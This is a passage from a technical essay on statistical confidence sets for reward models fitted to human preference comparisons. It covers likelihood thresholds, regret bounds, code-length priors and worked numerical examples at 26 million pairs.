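A Gaussian prior can do much better if the features vary mostly in a few directions. Let each weight have prior variance s², let ŵ be the weights that maximise the log-likelihood minus |w|²/(2s²), and let Σ be the average outer product of the feature differences. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the prior-weighted score is at most

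½·log det(I + s²nΣ/4) + |ŵ|²/(2s²)

nats below the log-likelihood of ŵ. Suppose s = 1, |ŵ| = 10, and the variance of the feature differences along the j-th principal direction is 1/j². For the same 26 million pairs and 4,096 weights, the cost is then about 3,300 nats. Kirschner and colleagues obtain the same kind of term for linear regression and note that it can be far smaller than the number of parameters. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) gives related ellipsoids for logistic regression that hold at every time, even when the learner chooses the inputs.

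### Why worst-case regret brings the count back

The regret formula in the table comes from a different use of the same proof. A predictor's regret is ℓ(r̂) − Qₙ, the amount by which the best fit in hindsight exceeds the running score. If some predictor has regret of at most B on every possible dataset, then B + log(1/δ) is a valid threshold below r̂. The predictor has to exist, but nobody has to run it. For a finite class of M functions, Bayesian averaging has B = log M, which gives the same threshold as the union bound.

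For a class that can memorise its labels, a worst-case regret bound B over n pairs can't be below about 0.693n. If the labels are coin flips, every predictor loses at least 0.693 nats per pair on average, while the best fit in hindsight loses almost nothing. This bound is therefore as uninformative as a threshold from the class's entropy. Running an actual predictor avoids the worst case, since real preference labels are not coin flips.

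### What the set contains at 26 million pairs

Suppose annotators choose the better response in each pair with probability 0.75, and a transformer's running loss averages 0.58 nats per pair over one epoch. The set then contains every reward function with a log-likelihood of at least −15.1 million. The 3 nats for δ are too small to change this rounded threshold.

| Reward function | Loss per training pair | Log-likelihood | In the set? |
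|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.562 | −14.6 million | Yes |
| Right direction, but predicts 65% instead of 75% | 0.586 | −15.2 million | No |
| Constant reward | 0.693 | −18.0 million | No |
| Memorises the labels, reversed on all other pairs | 0.007 | −0.2 million | Yes |

This threshold is far more informative than the one from counting, which kept the constant reward in the set until there were 128 billion pairs. The set now excludes the constant reward once the predictor's total log loss is more than 3 nats below that of coin flips. It even excludes a reward function that gets every comparison right but is underconfident. But it still contains the memorising reward, as any likelihood set that contains the truth must, so it doesn't help the cautious learner.

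The running score can also be used to test realizability, meaning whether a class contains r*. If it does, its best fit scores above Qₙ − log(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, so Wasserman and colleagues reject a class when none of its members reaches this level. If the best linear head on frozen features had a training loss of 0.60 in the example above, it would score 520,000 nats below the transformer's running score, and the test would reject the class of linear heads. A rejection could also mean that the labels aren't independent, since a predictor could exploit a dependence that no reward function captures.

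### Which members are provably accurate

To prove that the members of a set are accurate, we have to limit how often an inaccurate function fits the labels well. Weights make this possible for functions with short codes. Repeating the earlier square-root argument with the failure probability divided according to π gives, for all r at once,

n·H̄²(p_r, p*) ≤ log(1/π(r)) + log(1/δ) + ½[ℓ(r*) − ℓ(r)].

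If r is in the sequential set, the last bracket is at most ℓ(r*) − Qₙ + log(1/δ). In the example, the true reward beats the running score by about 460,000 nats, half of which adds 0.009 to the bound on the squared distance. The code length adds the rest:

- **An update in a 774-dimensional subspace** adds 0.0003, for a total bound of 0.009.
- **Rank-1 adapters on the query and value matrices** add 0.18, for a total of 0.19.
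- **All the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model at 2 bits each** add about 430, so the bound is vacuous.

The bound for the subspace update is well below 0.034, the constant reward's distance from the truth in this example. It holds on average over new pairs from the same distribution, and it doesn't require r* to have a short code or even to be a transformer. One quantity in the bound, ℓ(r*), isn't observable because it depends on how noisy the annotators are. Developers could estimate that noise by asking several people about the same pairs.

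Short codes also rule out most memorisation. If the responses in each pair are in random order and the code contains no information about which is better, the labels look like coin flips, so describing 26 million of them takes about 26 million bits on average. Lotfi and colleagues found a related effect in GPT-2 models trained on number sequences. As they rounded the weights more coarsely after training, accuracy fell much faster on random sequences than on sequences generated by simple rules.

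For members without short codes, the bound on the set's size again depends on the entropy of the class. Wasserman and colleagues bound the Hellinger diameter of the split-data set by a sum of three terms: the error of the initial estimate, √(log(1/δ)/n), and a radius they get from the same bracketing integral as Wong and Shen. Emmenegger and colleagues say that the worst-case size of their sets is hard to bound in general, and prove a bound only for generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression.

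When rewards are linear, the log-likelihood is concave, so the confidence set is convex, and a standard optimiser can find the largest and smallest reward difference that any member assigns to a given pair of responses. These extremes give a valid interval for that difference without any entropy calculation. For a transformer, the same search is not guaranteed to find the extremes, and even if it did, the memorising members would make the interval uninformative.

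PAC-Bayes bounds instead apply to the average squared distance of reward functions drawn from a distribution ρ, with KL(ρ‖π) replacing the code length. They could help a learner that samples its reward functions from ρ, but not the cautious learner, whose choice depends on the worst function in the set.

A developer could give the cautious learner a smaller set by discarding every function with a long code. The guarantee would then require r* to have a short code, which is the same assumption that makes restricted fine-tuning hard to justify. The weights still remove the need to choose one adapter size in advance. Spreading them equally over several sizes makes each code only slightly longer, and the data can then determine how long a code to use.
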